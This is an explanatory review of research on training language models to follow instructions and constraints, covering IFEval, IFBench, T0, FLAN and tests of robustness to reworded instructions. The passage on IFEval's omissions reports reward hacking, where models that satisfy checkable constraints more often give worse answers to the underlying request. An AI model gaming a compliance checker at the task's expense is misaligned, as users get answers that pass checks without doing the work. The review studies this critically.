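# How language models learn to follow instructions and constraints worded in different ways

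## Instructions, constraints and the ways a request can vary

Instruction following is the ability of a language model, a computer program that generates text, to do what a user asks in the form the user asks for. Users can word the same request in many ways, and they often add conditions, such as a word limit, a required keyword, or a table instead of prose. No training set can contain every combination, so researchers study both the training that produces the ability and generalization, which is how well the ability carries over to requests unlike those in the training data.

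### From continuing text to answering requests

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In *From Tokens To Agents*, Barolo (2026) gives the example of "The study found that", after which a model might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and smaller probabilities to thousands of other tokens. To generate text, the program picks one token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the calculation.

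Pretraining sets these probabilities. Developers run the model over trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, and at each position they compare its prediction with the token that actually follows. The penalty, called the loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. It is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Developers then reduce the loss by making small changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the right answers.

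Pretraining treats a request like any other text, so a model fresh from pretraining, known as a base model, continues the request instead of answering it. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) attributes the problem to the training objective, which taught GPT-3, the company's model at the time, to predict the next word of internet text rather than to do a user's task. In OpenAI's published sample, the prompt asked for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old, in a few sentences. GPT-3 produced four more requests of the same sort, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model guesses a pattern as if the prompt were text on a random webpage. Such a line could easily belong to a list of exercises on a webpage, so the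 continuation was reasonable by the standard of pretraining.

Two kinds of further training turn a base model into one that answers requests. One is supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the pretraining loss but trains the model on requests paired with good answers, so that it learns to imitate the answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 training prompts with contractor-written answers to fine-tune InstructGPT, the successor to GPT-3 and an early model of this type. When the training data cover many tasks, each stated as an instruction, the method is called instruction tuning. Early instruction-tuning datasets stated each task through several templates, which are fixed wordings with blanks for the details.

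Reinforcement learning starts from answers that the model itself generates. Each complete answer gets a score, called the reward, and the update makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable. To produce the reward, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt, then trained a second model to predict the rankings. They used its predictions as the reward, with a penalty that grew as the model being trained drifted from its fine-tuned starting point. If a program can judge the answer, it can supply the reward directly.

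Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning treat a word limit differently. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes fine-tuning as updating the model per token and reinforcement learning from human feedback as working on whole responses. A word limit applies to the whole response. When a request asks for at most 100 words, supervised fine-tuning on a 96-word answer makes each token of that answer more likely, but the loss doesn't include a word count, and the model never generates a complete answer whose length could be measured. Reinforcement learning can penalise a 130-word answer for exceeding the limit, but only if the reward depends on length.

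InstructGPT went through both stages, and the contractors preferred the answers of its largest version to those of the equally large GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They also found that it more often followed explicit conditions such as "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less." The contractors judged only the conditions that happened to occur in customers' prompts, so this finding shows that the training helped, but not which conditions a model follows or how well it responds when a condition changes.

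### Three ways to vary one request

An instruction is the part of a message that specifies what the model should do, and a constraint is an explicit condition on the answer. In the request "Summarise this article in at most 100 words," the instruction is to summarise the article and the constraint is the 100-word limit. This constraint is verifiable, meaning that a short program can check it without judgement, in this case by counting the words. "Write in a funny tone" is also a constraint, but it is not verifiable because checking it requires judgement.

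If a model handles this request well, a new wording tests whether it has learned more than the phrase. "Summarise this article in no more than 100 words" is a strict paraphrase, because it has the same meaning and the same answers would satisfy it. "Keep it under a hundred words or so" is a doubtful case. Read literally, "under a hundred" rules out an answer of exactly 100 words, while "or so" allows one of 104. A program that checks the original limit would mark the 104-word summary as a failure, though the user might be content with it. This affects measurements of the paraphrase gap, which is the fall in score when the wording of requests changes but their meaning stays the same. If the meaning changes too, part of the fall comes from the experiment rather than the model.

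One safeguard when rewording a request is to ask whether the checking program could keep the same settings. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule. In its example, a request for a blog post on sleep "with at least 400 words" is reworded to ask for a "blog-style article" that "should be at least 400 words long". The program stores the relation "at least" and the number 400, and both remain correct for the reworded request.

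A new value changes the quantity in a constraint but not its kind, as when the limit for a summary goes from at most 100 words to at most 110. The program then needs a new setting, but to a person this is barely a change. Dong and colleagues varied the word counts in 48 prompts and gave them to Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model. They found that a step as slight as that from "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many cases fail. Greater difficulty cannot explain this, because any answer that meets the first limit also meets the second. Chance differences between generated answers may account for some of the failures.

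Larger changes in a constraint's values between training and testing cause a different problem. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) trained a model on one range of values and tested it on a separate range, for instance sentence limits between 20 and 40 in training and between 1 and 20 in testing. The model consistently scored lower than it did after training on the test range, even though the kind of constraint was the same.

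A new constraint changes the kind of condition, as in "Summarise this article without using any word twice." Practice at keeping a summary under 100 words is of little use here, because the model has to keep track of every word it has already written, including "the" and "of". The program that checks the summary also needs a different test.

These are separate tests of generalization, and passing one does not imply passing another. A model may recognize dozens of phrasings of a word limit and still miss the limit when the number is unusual. Another may meet any limit from 50 to 800 words, but only if the request contains the words "at most". Both could fail completely on a constraint on repeated words. An experiment that reports better generalization has to specify which of the three it varied.

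### IFEval, the test most later work builds on

Using a program to count compliance became the standard approach with IFEval (Instruction-Following Eval), which Zhou, Lu and colleagues introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). It consists of 541 prompts and covers 25 types of constraint that a program can check, which the paper calls "verifiable instructions". Some concern length in words, sentences or paragraphs. Others require or forbid keywords, fix the number of bullet points, prohibit commas, prescribe the exact closing phrase, or require the whole answer to be in Thai, in lower case or in JSON (a data format that programs read). According to *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026), 305 of the prompts have one constraint, 179 have two and 57 have three, for a total of 834.

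Zhou and colleagues began by adding stock sentences for randomly combined constraints to a list of tasks. They used a language model to find and discard the illogical prompts, used it again to reword the rest, and then checked and edited every prompt by hand. The filtering was needed because randomly combined constraints can contradict each other, as when one asks for five paragraphs and another for fewer than 20 words. They varied the wording because, with a single stock sentence per constraint, a high score might reflect only skill with that sentence. The ban on commas, for example, appears as "Do not use any commas", "refrain from using commas" and "Commas are not allowed in the song". The values in the constraints also vary.

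One prompt in the paper includes the question of who built the first artificial ice rink, a request for the keys Name, Location and Year, and the constraint "Use less than 487 words." The answer gives John Gamgee, London, England, and 1876, and is 11 words long with its labels and numbering. The program only needs to compare 11 with 487 to record a pass. It does not check the three keys, since only the word limit counts as a verifiable constraint in this prompt.

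In strict scoring, the program checks the answer exactly as the model produced it. This produces some failures that a reader would call unfair. For example, if a prompt requires the answer to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark the bold type break the match. Loose scoring therefore checks eight versions of the answer and records a pass if any of them passes. These are the original answer and the seven copies made by removing the asterisks, the first line, the last line or any combination of these.

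This leniency can pass answers that break the constraint. Suppose that, for the 100-word summary, a model writes "Sure, here is the summary:" on its own line, followed by 98 words. Strict scoring counts 103 words and records a failure. Loose scoring drops the first line, counts 98 and records a pass, and most users would probably agree with that result. But if the first line had been part of the summary, dropping it would have excused an answer that was too long. Zhou and colleagues therefore offer the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

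Each rule yields two percentages. The prompt-level score is the share of prompts in which the model satisfies every constraint, and the constraint-level score is the share of individual constraints it satisfies. In late 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 satisfied 76.9% of prompts and 83.6% of constraints under strict scoring, and 79.3% and 85.4% under loose scoring. Google's PaLM 2 S satisfied 43.1% of prompts under strict scoring. Two reports on the same model can therefore differ by several points because they use different versions of the score.

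Models have since come close to the maximum score on IFEval, and Dong and colleagues measured 95.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5. Such a score is evidence that a model can follow 25 kinds of constraint across a mixture of wordings and values. It does not show whether the model would still follow a particular request if it were reworded, because IFEval does not test each request in several wordings. It also does not show how well the model follows new kinds of constraint. To test this, Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench, which has 58 constraint types that do not occur in IFEval. They reported in 2025 that many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, while models as strong as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. They conclude that most models overfit to the familiar constraints, that is, fit them too closely for the skill to transfer. The comparison somewhat overstates the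 case, since they also chose the new constraints to be challenging, so part of the drop is due to difficulty as well as novelty. One constraint, for example, requires two declarative sentences for every question, which would be awkward even after practice.

*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), which describes a company's in-house model, calls the prompts in IFEval and IFBench synthetic, mostly English and unrepresentative of the requests that deployed systems receive.

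A larger omission is the quality of the answer. If the model had named the wrong man, city and year for the ice rink, its 11-word answer would still have passed. A summary of at most 100 words passes even if it summarises the wrong article. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) scored frontier models both on satisfying the constraints and on how well they answered the underlying request, and found that models with higher compliance tended to give lower-quality answers. All the models answered well when they received the request alone. Quality fell when a constraint was added, and it fell furthest in the models that complied most.

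Two explanations fit that pattern. Training that rewards only compliance may teach a model to neglect the task. Some constraints also make any answer that follows them worse, so a model that ignores them can give a better answer. Pyatkin and colleagues mention a request for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice. Many models prioritise the recipe, while models trained with constraint checks as the reward tend to prioritise the constraint. Following the constraint is bound to make the recipe worse, because even a word like "add" can appear only once. When a task has a known right answer, a test can at least score correctness as well as compliance. MathIF does this with 420 mathematics problems that have IFEval-style constraints attached.

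## T0 and FLAN: many tasks, several wordings of each

In September and October 2021, two groups published nearly the same method for teaching language models to follow instructions. Both started from the observation that GPT-3 could sometimes perform a task from a description, without worked examples, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. One explanation was that web text already contains examples of tasks. Many websites list trivia questions with their answers, for instance, so a model that learns to predict those pages gets practice in answering questions. But the ability required a very large model and depended on the wording of the request. The two groups tried to produce it deliberately by training models on many tasks, each with a description.

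In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues called the method instruction tuning and used it to turn a Google model with 137 billion parameters into FLAN. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), Sanh, Webson and colleagues used it to make T0, which has 11 billion parameters. Some earlier models had been trained on many datasets in one fixed layout, and they typically failed when the layout changed. Both groups therefore wrote several templates for each dataset.

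### From a labelled dataset to a request

Neither group wrote new exercises. They took datasets that researchers had built for specialised programs and restated the contents as requests. One such dataset is Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE), in which each item consists of two texts and a label that records whether the second follows from the first. Researchers call this task natural language inference. One RTE item pairs "No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet" with "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq", and its label means "does not follow". Three templates turn this item into three requests:

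- If "No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet" is true, is it also true that "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq"?
- No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet. Are we justified in saying that "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq"?
- Suppose no weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet. Can we infer that "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq"?

The right answer to all three wordings is "no", which a second template produces from the label. The first wording follows a template from Sanh and colleagues. The other two come from *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021), a critique of these models.

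Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates for each of 62 datasets and picked one at random for each training example. Sanh and colleagues put out an open call, and 36 contributors from 24 institutions helped build a collection of 2,073 templates for 177 datasets. The organisers encouraged variety. For example, one template for pairs of Quora questions is worded as a question from a site administrator about whether to merge two posts as duplicates. Both groups also included templates that reverse a task, so that the model has to write a film review, for example, instead of judging whether a given review is positive.

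After supervised fine-tuning on the mixture, both groups tested their models on types of task they had left out of training. Wei and colleagues trained a separate FLAN model for each held-out type, so the one tested on RTE had been tuned on no natural language inference tasks, in any wording. Sanh and colleagues trained one T0 model with four types held out. Without worked examples, and with the best template for each dataset, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11, although GPT-3 was 16 times larger. But FLAN beat its own base model on only three of seven tasks that mostly amount to finishing a sentence or paragraph. An instruction adds little to these tasks because a base model already continues text.

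### More wordings against more datasets

To test whether the extra templates mattered, Sanh and colleagues trained several versions of their model on the same datasets for the same number of steps, varying the number of templates per dataset. They scored each version on 11 held-out datasets with every available template. For each dataset they recorded the median score, which indicates how the model does with a typical wording, and the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the scores. A wide range means the result depends heavily on the wording.

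Even one template per dataset raised scores well above the untuned model's, though it did not consistently narrow the range. Increasing the number of templates from one to an average of 5.7 raised the median on 8 of the 11 datasets and narrowed the range on 7. Increasing the average further to 8.03 raised the median on 9 and narrowed the range on 8.

Only the increase from one to 5.7 templates tests wording alone, because the templates added after that were the turned-around ones, which introduce new tasks as well as new phrasing. The evidence that extra templates narrow the range is also weak. If they made no difference and each range were equally likely to narrow or widen, at least 7 of the 11 ranges would narrow about 27% of the time.

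When the group increased the number of training datasets from 39 to 49, and then to 55, the median score rose both times on all five datasets they tested, but the range narrowed on only one of the five the first time and two the second. Some templates did badly whatever the training, so the gap widened when the others improved.

A narrow range of scores across wordings can also mean that the model does poorly with all of them. The T0 team tested GPT-3 with ten templates for RTE, a task where guessing scores about 50%. With nine of the templates, GPT-3's median score was 53% and the interquartile range was only 1.3 points.

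In an appendix, Wei and colleagues report a similar experiment with 1, 4 or 10 templates per dataset, and with either one or up to four datasets for each type of training task. More datasets improved performance on three held-out types of task by almost 10% on average. More templates had a negligible effect with one dataset per type, and none with four. They call this striking because they had written ten templates to keep the model from overfitting to any one of them. They tentatively suggest that such a large model does not easily overfit to a single task.

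Several differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement. Sanh and colleagues point to their templates, which were longer and more inventive. A model may learn little more from ten variations on a short question than from one, whereas the Quora administrator's request has a different structure. T0 was also less than a tenth the size of FLAN, and its pretraining differed, beginning with filling gaps in text. The FLAN appendix reports average performance, which would not show a narrower range. This difference in measurement cannot be the whole explanation, because T0's median improved as well. Neither group varied these factors one at a time.

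FLAN's main results show that the model was still sensitive to wording on new tasks after training with ten templates per dataset. Its average on RTE was 78.3%, with a standard deviation of 7.9 points between templates. On CommitmentBank, another inference dataset, the average was 64.1% and the standard deviation 14.7 points, though the test had only 56 items, so 14.7 points is about eight answers. Adding worked examples to the request reduced the standard deviation to 4.4 points on CommitmentBank, but only to 6.9 on RTE. The same team wrote the training and test templates, so the test templates were probably easier than the instructions written by strangers that later researchers tried.

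### One wording per task, and requests from customers

For *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) instead collected 1,616 tasks with a single instruction for each. An instruction consisted of a definition, 57 words long on average, and a few worked examples. They trained a model called Tk-Instruct on up to 757 of the English tasks and tested it on 119 others. They scored its answers with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer from 0 to 100.

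The score rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of training tasks doubled. Adding more examples of each task helped only up to 64 per task. A model with 770 million parameters scored 48.0 after training on 757 tasks, about the same as a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 128 tasks (48.4). A model can therefore learn to handle new tasks without seeing the same task in two wordings. Varied wording may still have helped, because each task had its own definition, so the experiment increased the number of tasks and the number of wordings together.

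Wang and colleagues also found that a model trained on one style of instruction could do poorly with another. Given only a definition, a model trained on definitions scored 45.0, while a model trained on pairs of worked examples scored 22.4. On the same benchmark, T0 scored only 32.3, compared with 30.2 for its untuned base model and 62.0 for a Tk-Instruct model of the same size. Wang and colleagues suspect this was because T0's training prompts differed in style from their own instructions.

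*The Flan Collection* (2023) merged the popular public collections, added templates, and mixed several prompt formats in training. Models trained on it outperformed those trained on the earlier collections, often by large margins. Since the tasks, templates and formats all changed, the comparison does not measure how much the new wordings contributed.

T0 and FLAN began with existing datasets, and researchers imagined how someone might ask for the answers. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues instead used prompts that people had submitted to earlier InstructGPT models through the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models. Each prompt had its user's own phrasing and conditions. The public collections offered much less practice with conditions such as word limits. T0's organisers had replaced prompts that required explicit counting, and the tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions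 mostly called for short answers. However, OpenAI did not release its prompts, so outside researchers could not use them to repeat T0's experiment, which varied the number of wordings per task.

### Misleading instructions that work

A tuned model could do well on a new task without using the instruction if the rest of the prompt revealed the task. Webson and Pavlick tested this by giving models natural language inference items with instructions for something else. One template put the question "Is that grammatically correct?" between the two texts. All the texts in RTE, an inference dataset, are grammatical, so a model that followed the instruction would always answer yes and match the inference labels 52.7% of the time. T0++, a version of T0 trained on more datasets, matched them 78% of the time. It also scored 78% with a proper instruction, "Are we justified in saying", and 72% when an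 irrelevant remark about Middle English inflections replaced the instruction.

Over all the templates, T0++ did significantly better with proper instructions than with misleading, irrelevant or missing ones, and it was the only model that did so without training examples. A version of T0 with 3 billion parameters did about as well with misleading instructions as with proper ones. When given a few training examples, the models learned as fast with irrelevant templates as with proper ones. The choice of answer words mattered much more. After 32 examples, ALBERT, a small model, scored 22 points higher when "yes" meant that the second text followed from the first than when "no" meant this.

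A model that ignores its instructions will score the same under every paraphrase. T0's narrow range of scores across wordings is therefore evidence of skill with paraphrases only if its answers also change when the meaning of the instruction changes. For this reason, Webson and Pavlick describe T0 as in some sense too robust.

Their argument assumed that people would do badly with such prompts. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* with an online experiment that drew 597 responses. For the misleading instructions, they chose items on which following the instruction and judging the inference lead to opposite answers.

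The assumption was half right. With the irrelevant remark about Middle English, people scored 79% and T0++ scored 83%. Without a usable instruction, people evidently also guess that they should say whether one text supports the other, so success with irrelevant prompts does not count against a model. With misleading instructions, people mostly did what the instruction said. When the prompt asked whether two texts had the same meaning, they answered that question and scored 0% on inference. T0++ scored 100%, which means it judged the inference anyway, and Flan-T5, a later Google model, scored 60%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was closer to people across all the misleading instructions, but its results varied widely and it also scored 100% on the same-meaning prompt.

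Later work gives another reason to test people before using them as a standard. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) repeated an earlier comparison in which people had done very well on short puzzle texts. People again did very well when they could look back at the text while reading the question. When rereading was harder, their accuracy fell below that of GPT-4 and Falcon-180B-chat, and OpenAI's o1 made no errors. The study tested comprehension rather than instruction following, so it does not show whether newer models would resist a misleading template.

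### Learning the format of the answer

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, proposed that instruction tuning mostly teaches a model what an answer should look like. They trained the 770-million-parameter Tk-Instruct on altered copies of Super-NaturalInstructions. In one copy, they reduced the task definitions to the list of permitted answers for classification tasks and removed them for most others. Models trained and tested this way did almost as well as models with the full definitions. In another copy, they gave the worked examples wrong answers, which did little harm as long as the model saw no more than 50 training items per task.

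They compared the tuned model with random guessing among the permitted answers, which is right 42.6% of the time on the classification tasks. The untuned model scored 12.8%, largely because only 27% of its answers were on the permitted list. After training on one item per task, 97% of its answers were on the list and it scored 43%, rising to 52% with 200 items per task. Guessing in the right format would account for about 30 of the 39 points gained.

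The case is weaker for the instructions themselves. Even without the definition, each request contained two worked examples, from which a model could infer the task. Wang and colleagues found that adding the definition to two examples raised a larger model's score from 49.3 to 54.3. Wei and colleagues also trained a version of FLAN on inputs and outputs without instructions. Tested with ordinary instructions, it averaged 37.3 on four held-out types of task, compared with 55.2 for the normal FLAN. A version given only the task and dataset names, in both training and testing, averaged 47.0.

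Format cannot explain T0's original gains either. Sanh and colleagues scored both T0 and its untuned base model by taking the permitted answer with the highest probability, so neither could answer in the wrong format. But when Kung and Peng tested T0 on Super-NaturalInstructions, it at first scored 34% on classification, which is below random guessing, and about a third of its answers were not on the permitted list. When they restricted it to the list, it scored 51%. Part of its low score was therefore due to format, and the score understated how well it could do the tasks.

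Kung and Peng also tested Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model that Stanford researchers had tuned on 52,000 varied instructions. When they removed the definition without training Alpaca further, its score fell from 44.4 to 34.8 on free-text tasks, but by only 3.4 points on classification. Alpaca evidently used the definition when there was no short list of answers to choose from. The format explanation fits best when the model is small, there is little training data and the task is classification. Kung and Peng did not test models above 7 billion parameters or models trained with human feedback.

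### How many different instructions a model needs

Real datasets mix instructions with knowledge and reasoning, so it is hard to tell what a model has learned from each. In *Only-IF*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) built an artificial task that requires almost nothing except following an instruction. The model receives a replacement rule and a string of letters, and has to apply the rule to the first match. If the rule replaces "aa" with "bac" and the string is "caaba", the correct output is "cbacba".

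Each small model was trained on one million examples, and the models differed only in how many distinct rules those examples covered. A model with 100 rules had 10,000 examples of each, while one with 10,000 rules had 100. Models trained on more than 1,000 rules succeeded on new rules, but those trained on fewer than 300 failed, however many examples of each rule they had. The rules also had to be of different kinds. Models trained only on highly patterned strings, such as "aaabbbccc", failed on less patterned ones, and mixing patterns helped only if the mixture was varied enough.

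These thresholds apply to tiny models trained from scratch. *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024), which reports similar symbolic experiments, concedes that the setup may leave out factors such as language and knowledge from pretraining. "Diversity" here means that each new rule asks for a different operation. No experiment words the same rule in several ways, so the results support FLAN's finding about datasets more than T0's finding about templates.

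Zhang and colleagues then tuned Mistral-7B, an ordinary pretrained model, on a collection of mostly mathematics and coding problems. In some versions they replaced part of it with general instructions from either OpenOrca or Alpaca's training data, both public. They replaced 10,000 examples in the smallest mixture and 20,000 in the others. The table gives the average IFEval scores.

| Total training examples | Mathematics and code only | With OpenOrca | With Alpaca |
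|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 25.3 | 43.9 | 36.4 |
| 40,000 | 24.0 | 46.3 | 37.1 |
| 60,000 | 22.0 | 46.7 | 31.9 |
| 80,000 | 24.7 | 42.3 | 33.0 |

Quadrupling the mathematics and code data did not improve the model's ability to follow constraints, while adding general instructions improved it at every size. Variety may not be the only reason, because general instructions also resemble IFEval's requests more than mathematics problems do. OpenOrca helped more than the same amount of Alpaca data, which suggests that the content of the added instructions also matters.

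Since 2025, work on constraints has found a narrower version of the same problem. Pyatkin and colleagues found that models score lower on IFBench than on IFEval, and Dong and colleagues found that models can fail when a word limit changes slightly. The tests of T0 and FLAN would not have revealed either weakness, because they varied the task and its wording but did not separately vary the conditions on the answer.

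## Testing tuned models on instructions written by other people

The T0 and FLAN teams each used one pool of writers for both training and test templates, so their results don't show how well a tuned model follows instructions worded by other people. For *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) recruited 36 graduate students in natural language processing, who wrote 319 new instructions for standard test tasks. The researchers then compared how well models performed with these instructions and with instructions from the models' training data.

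The comparison covered T0++, two sizes of Flan-T5 and two of Alpaca, ranging from 3 to 13 billion parameters. These models are long out of date, but the design of the comparison is still interesting, partly because it is hard to repeat with current models.

### Seen and new instructions

The test items came from two benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-bench Lite. MMLU has multiple-choice questions that require expert knowledge in 57 subjects. BIG-bench Lite is a subset of BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks by many contributors. Sun and colleagues used 14 of the Lite tasks. Eight were question-answering tasks, four had yes-or-no answers and two were classification tasks.

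To find seen instructions, the researchers searched each model's tuning data by hand for instructions general enough to fit any task of one type. For example, "Pick one category for the following text" works for almost any classification task. They compared these with 160 of the students' instructions, 20 for MMLU as a whole and 10 for each of the other tasks. The test items stayed the same, and the model's choice was the permitted answer with the highest probability.

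The table gives the average accuracy over four groups: MMLU and the three types of BIG-bench Lite task. The spread is the standard deviation across instructions.

| Model | Seen instructions | New instructions | Fall | Spread, seen | Spread, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3 billion | 57.3 | 54.2 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | 61.4 | 59.2 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.2 |
| T0++, 11 billion | 52.6 | 49.8 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
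| Alpaca, 7 billion | 44.1 | 38.5 | 5.6 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| Alpaca, 13 billion | 49.1 | 43.9 | 5.2 | 2.3 | 4.9 |

Every model did worse with the new instructions, by 3.8 points on average. The study's text reports larger drops of more than five points across the models and 6.9 for the larger Flan-T5. This report uses the figures from the study's main results table because the task-by-task results in the appendix come close to them. It corrects the published spread for the larger Alpaca with new instructions from 14.0 to 4.9, the average of the spreads for the four groups.

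The spread at least doubled for every model except T0++. This may matter more than the average to someone who tries only one instruction. On a task about describing lines of code, the larger Flan-T5 scored 83.6% with seen instructions, with a spread of 1.7 points. With the students' instructions, it scored 72.9% with a spread of 22.2 points, which means that some of those instructions worked well and others failed badly.

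A few tasks account for much of the average fall. The largest fall for any type of task was 15.7 points, for the smaller Alpaca on classification, which has only two tasks. With new instructions, the model did slightly better at identifying languages but fell from 51.4% to 18.1% on Vitamin C, a fact-checking task. Without Vitamin C, its overall fall would be about 1.3 points instead of 5.6, and the larger Alpaca's would be about 0.9 instead of 5.2. T0++ lost 11.4 points on yes-or-no tasks, mostly because its score on one of them fell from 99.6% to 60.9%. No other model scored above 77% on that task, so T0++'s near-perfect score with seen instructions also needs explaining.

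The two sets of instructions also differed in how specific they were, not only in novelty. The seen instructions were general, while the students wrote theirs for a particular task. On MMLU, where both sets were general, the drops in score were small. Only the smaller Alpaca lost more than a point, and T0++ gained 0.2.

Giving a model a new kind of task is different from only rewording its instructions. Ni, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness to Instructions of Large Language Models*, presented the same sentences either as multiple-choice questions, a format familiar to the models, or as relation extraction, an unfamiliar task in which the model names the relationship between two people or organisations. The larger Flan-T5's score fell from 66.8 to 49.8 on one dataset but only from 51.5 to 51.3 on another. Scores also fell in most of the other comparisons, though they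 rose in several. The 17-point fall is far larger than the typical effect of new wording in Sun and colleagues' results, but the model had to do a different task as well as read a different instruction.

### A wrong instruction from the training data

Sun and colleagues also gave the larger Flan-T5 instructions that did not fit the task. On seven BIG-bench datasets, they compared the students' instructions with several alternatives, including the seen instruction from the most similar training task and a seen instruction for a completely different task that called for the same form of answer. The model averaged 60.5% with the instruction from the similar task, 57.4% with the wrong one and 56.8% with the students' correct ones.

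They call it striking that a wrong instruction the model had seen in training could beat a right one. But the difference is only 0.6 points, while the standard deviations between instructions are about 2 points. The wrong instruction did better on four datasets and worse on three. It is safer to say that the two worked about equally well, which is still odd.

The model's performance did depend on what the instruction said. With a nonsensical instruction, its average fell to 39.3%. When Sun and colleagues negated the similar instruction to tell the model not to do the task, the average was 30.0%. This low score may mean that the model followed the instruction, since doing so should lead it to avoid the right answer. On two of the seven datasets, though, negation made little difference.

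The wrong instruction probably worked because it still specified the form of the answer, and the item supplied the rest. Kung and Peng's results on answer formats and Webson and Pavlick's on misleading templates suggest the same explanation. The comparison does not show that familiar words are better than correct ones in general. An instruction that changed the form of the answer, such as one to write a poem instead of choosing an option, would be a harder test.

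### Model size and the distance between instructions

Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment with five sizes of Flan-T5, from 80 million to 11 billion parameters, and found no tendency for larger models to depend less on familiar wording. On MMLU, the smallest model scored 0.2 points higher with new instructions, while the two largest scored 0.6 and 0.5 points lower. On the eight question-answering tasks from BIG-bench Lite, new instructions lowered scores by about 2 points at 250 million parameters and about 3 at 11 billion. The results for the other types of task went up and down as size increased.

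The smallest model scored 29% on MMLU, where guessing among the four options would score 25%, so its score could fall only slightly before reaching chance. The experiment also only tested models up to 11 billion parameters, and Sun and colleagues leave open whether models above 175 billion would do better.

They then looked into why some new instructions did worse than others. Each layer of a language model turns the text into lists of numbers called representations. For each request, they took the second-to-last layer's representation at the first token of the answer and measured its straight-line distance from the representation produced by the nearest seen instruction.

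The average distance was 19.8 for MMLU, where accuracy fell by 0.5 points; 25.3 for the yes-or-no tasks, where it fell by 2.0; 26.1 for classification, where it fell by 2.8; and 37.9 for question answering, where it fell by 3.4. Accuracy fell more in the groups with larger average distances, but there are only four groups. Across individual instructions, the relationship was weak. If there were no relationship at all, chance would produce one at least this strong about 8% of the time.

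Even a strong relationship would be hard to interpret. This layer comes just before the model calculates the probabilities of its first answer token. If a new instruction leads the model towards a different answer, the representation will usually differ too, so the distance may reflect the change in the answer rather than explain it.

### Adding worked examples

Worked examples reduce the effect of wording. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Learning from Task Instructions*, had found this a few months earlier with models tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions. They damaged the task definitions by deleting, replacing or shuffling words, and tested the models with and without two examples. The table shows the 3-billion-parameter model's results on textual entailment.

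| Definition given to the model | No examples | Two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.1 | 46.6 |
| Common words such as "the" deleted | 31.6 | 44.5 |
| Words in random order | 8.6 | 41.5 |
| Definition of another task | 1.2 | 28.3 |

Gu and colleagues conclude that a random definition with two correct examples mostly works better than a correct definition alone. But each did better in three of the six task categories they scored by exact match, so "mostly" is too strong for those. The examples clearly gave the model much of the information it would otherwise have gotten from the definition.

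Most of these alterations are not paraphrases, because shuffled words no longer form an instruction. For a fairer test of wording, three graduate students rewrote the definitions of 23 tasks, and two checkers had to accept each version. When the request included two examples, an 11-billion-parameter model's average score changed by at most about 2 points in 11 of 12 categories. In the twelfth, coreference resolution (working out what a pronoun refers to), it fell by 5.3 points.

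The models did much worse on a separate collection of prompts that were about 11 words long and had no examples. They had learned from paragraph-length definitions, and many of the new tasks were unlike those in training, so this result doesn't separate the effect of the unfamiliar prompt style from that of the unfamiliar tasks.

Sun and colleagues also repeated their tests with one example in each request, and the difference in scores between seen and new instructions shrank. On MMLU, it disappeared for the larger Flan-T5. On the code task, the model still scored 85.3% with seen instructions and 75.0% with new ones.

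Examples only partly help when people ask for constraints. Two examples can show that the answer should be "yes" or "no", but two short summaries don't show whether the limit is 50 words or 100, so the model still has to get the limit from the request.

### A penalty for inconsistent answers

Sun and colleagues proposed a way to train models to give the same answer to equivalent instructions. They tried it on the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 and the smaller version of Alpaca.

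The researchers first had GPT-4 paraphrase the instructions in about 1,000 examples from each model's tuning data, keeping the answers the same. They then put a soft prompt in front of every request. A model converts each token into a list of numbers before processing it, and a soft prompt consists of extra lists that correspond to no actual words. Training adjusted only these numbers and left the original model frozen.

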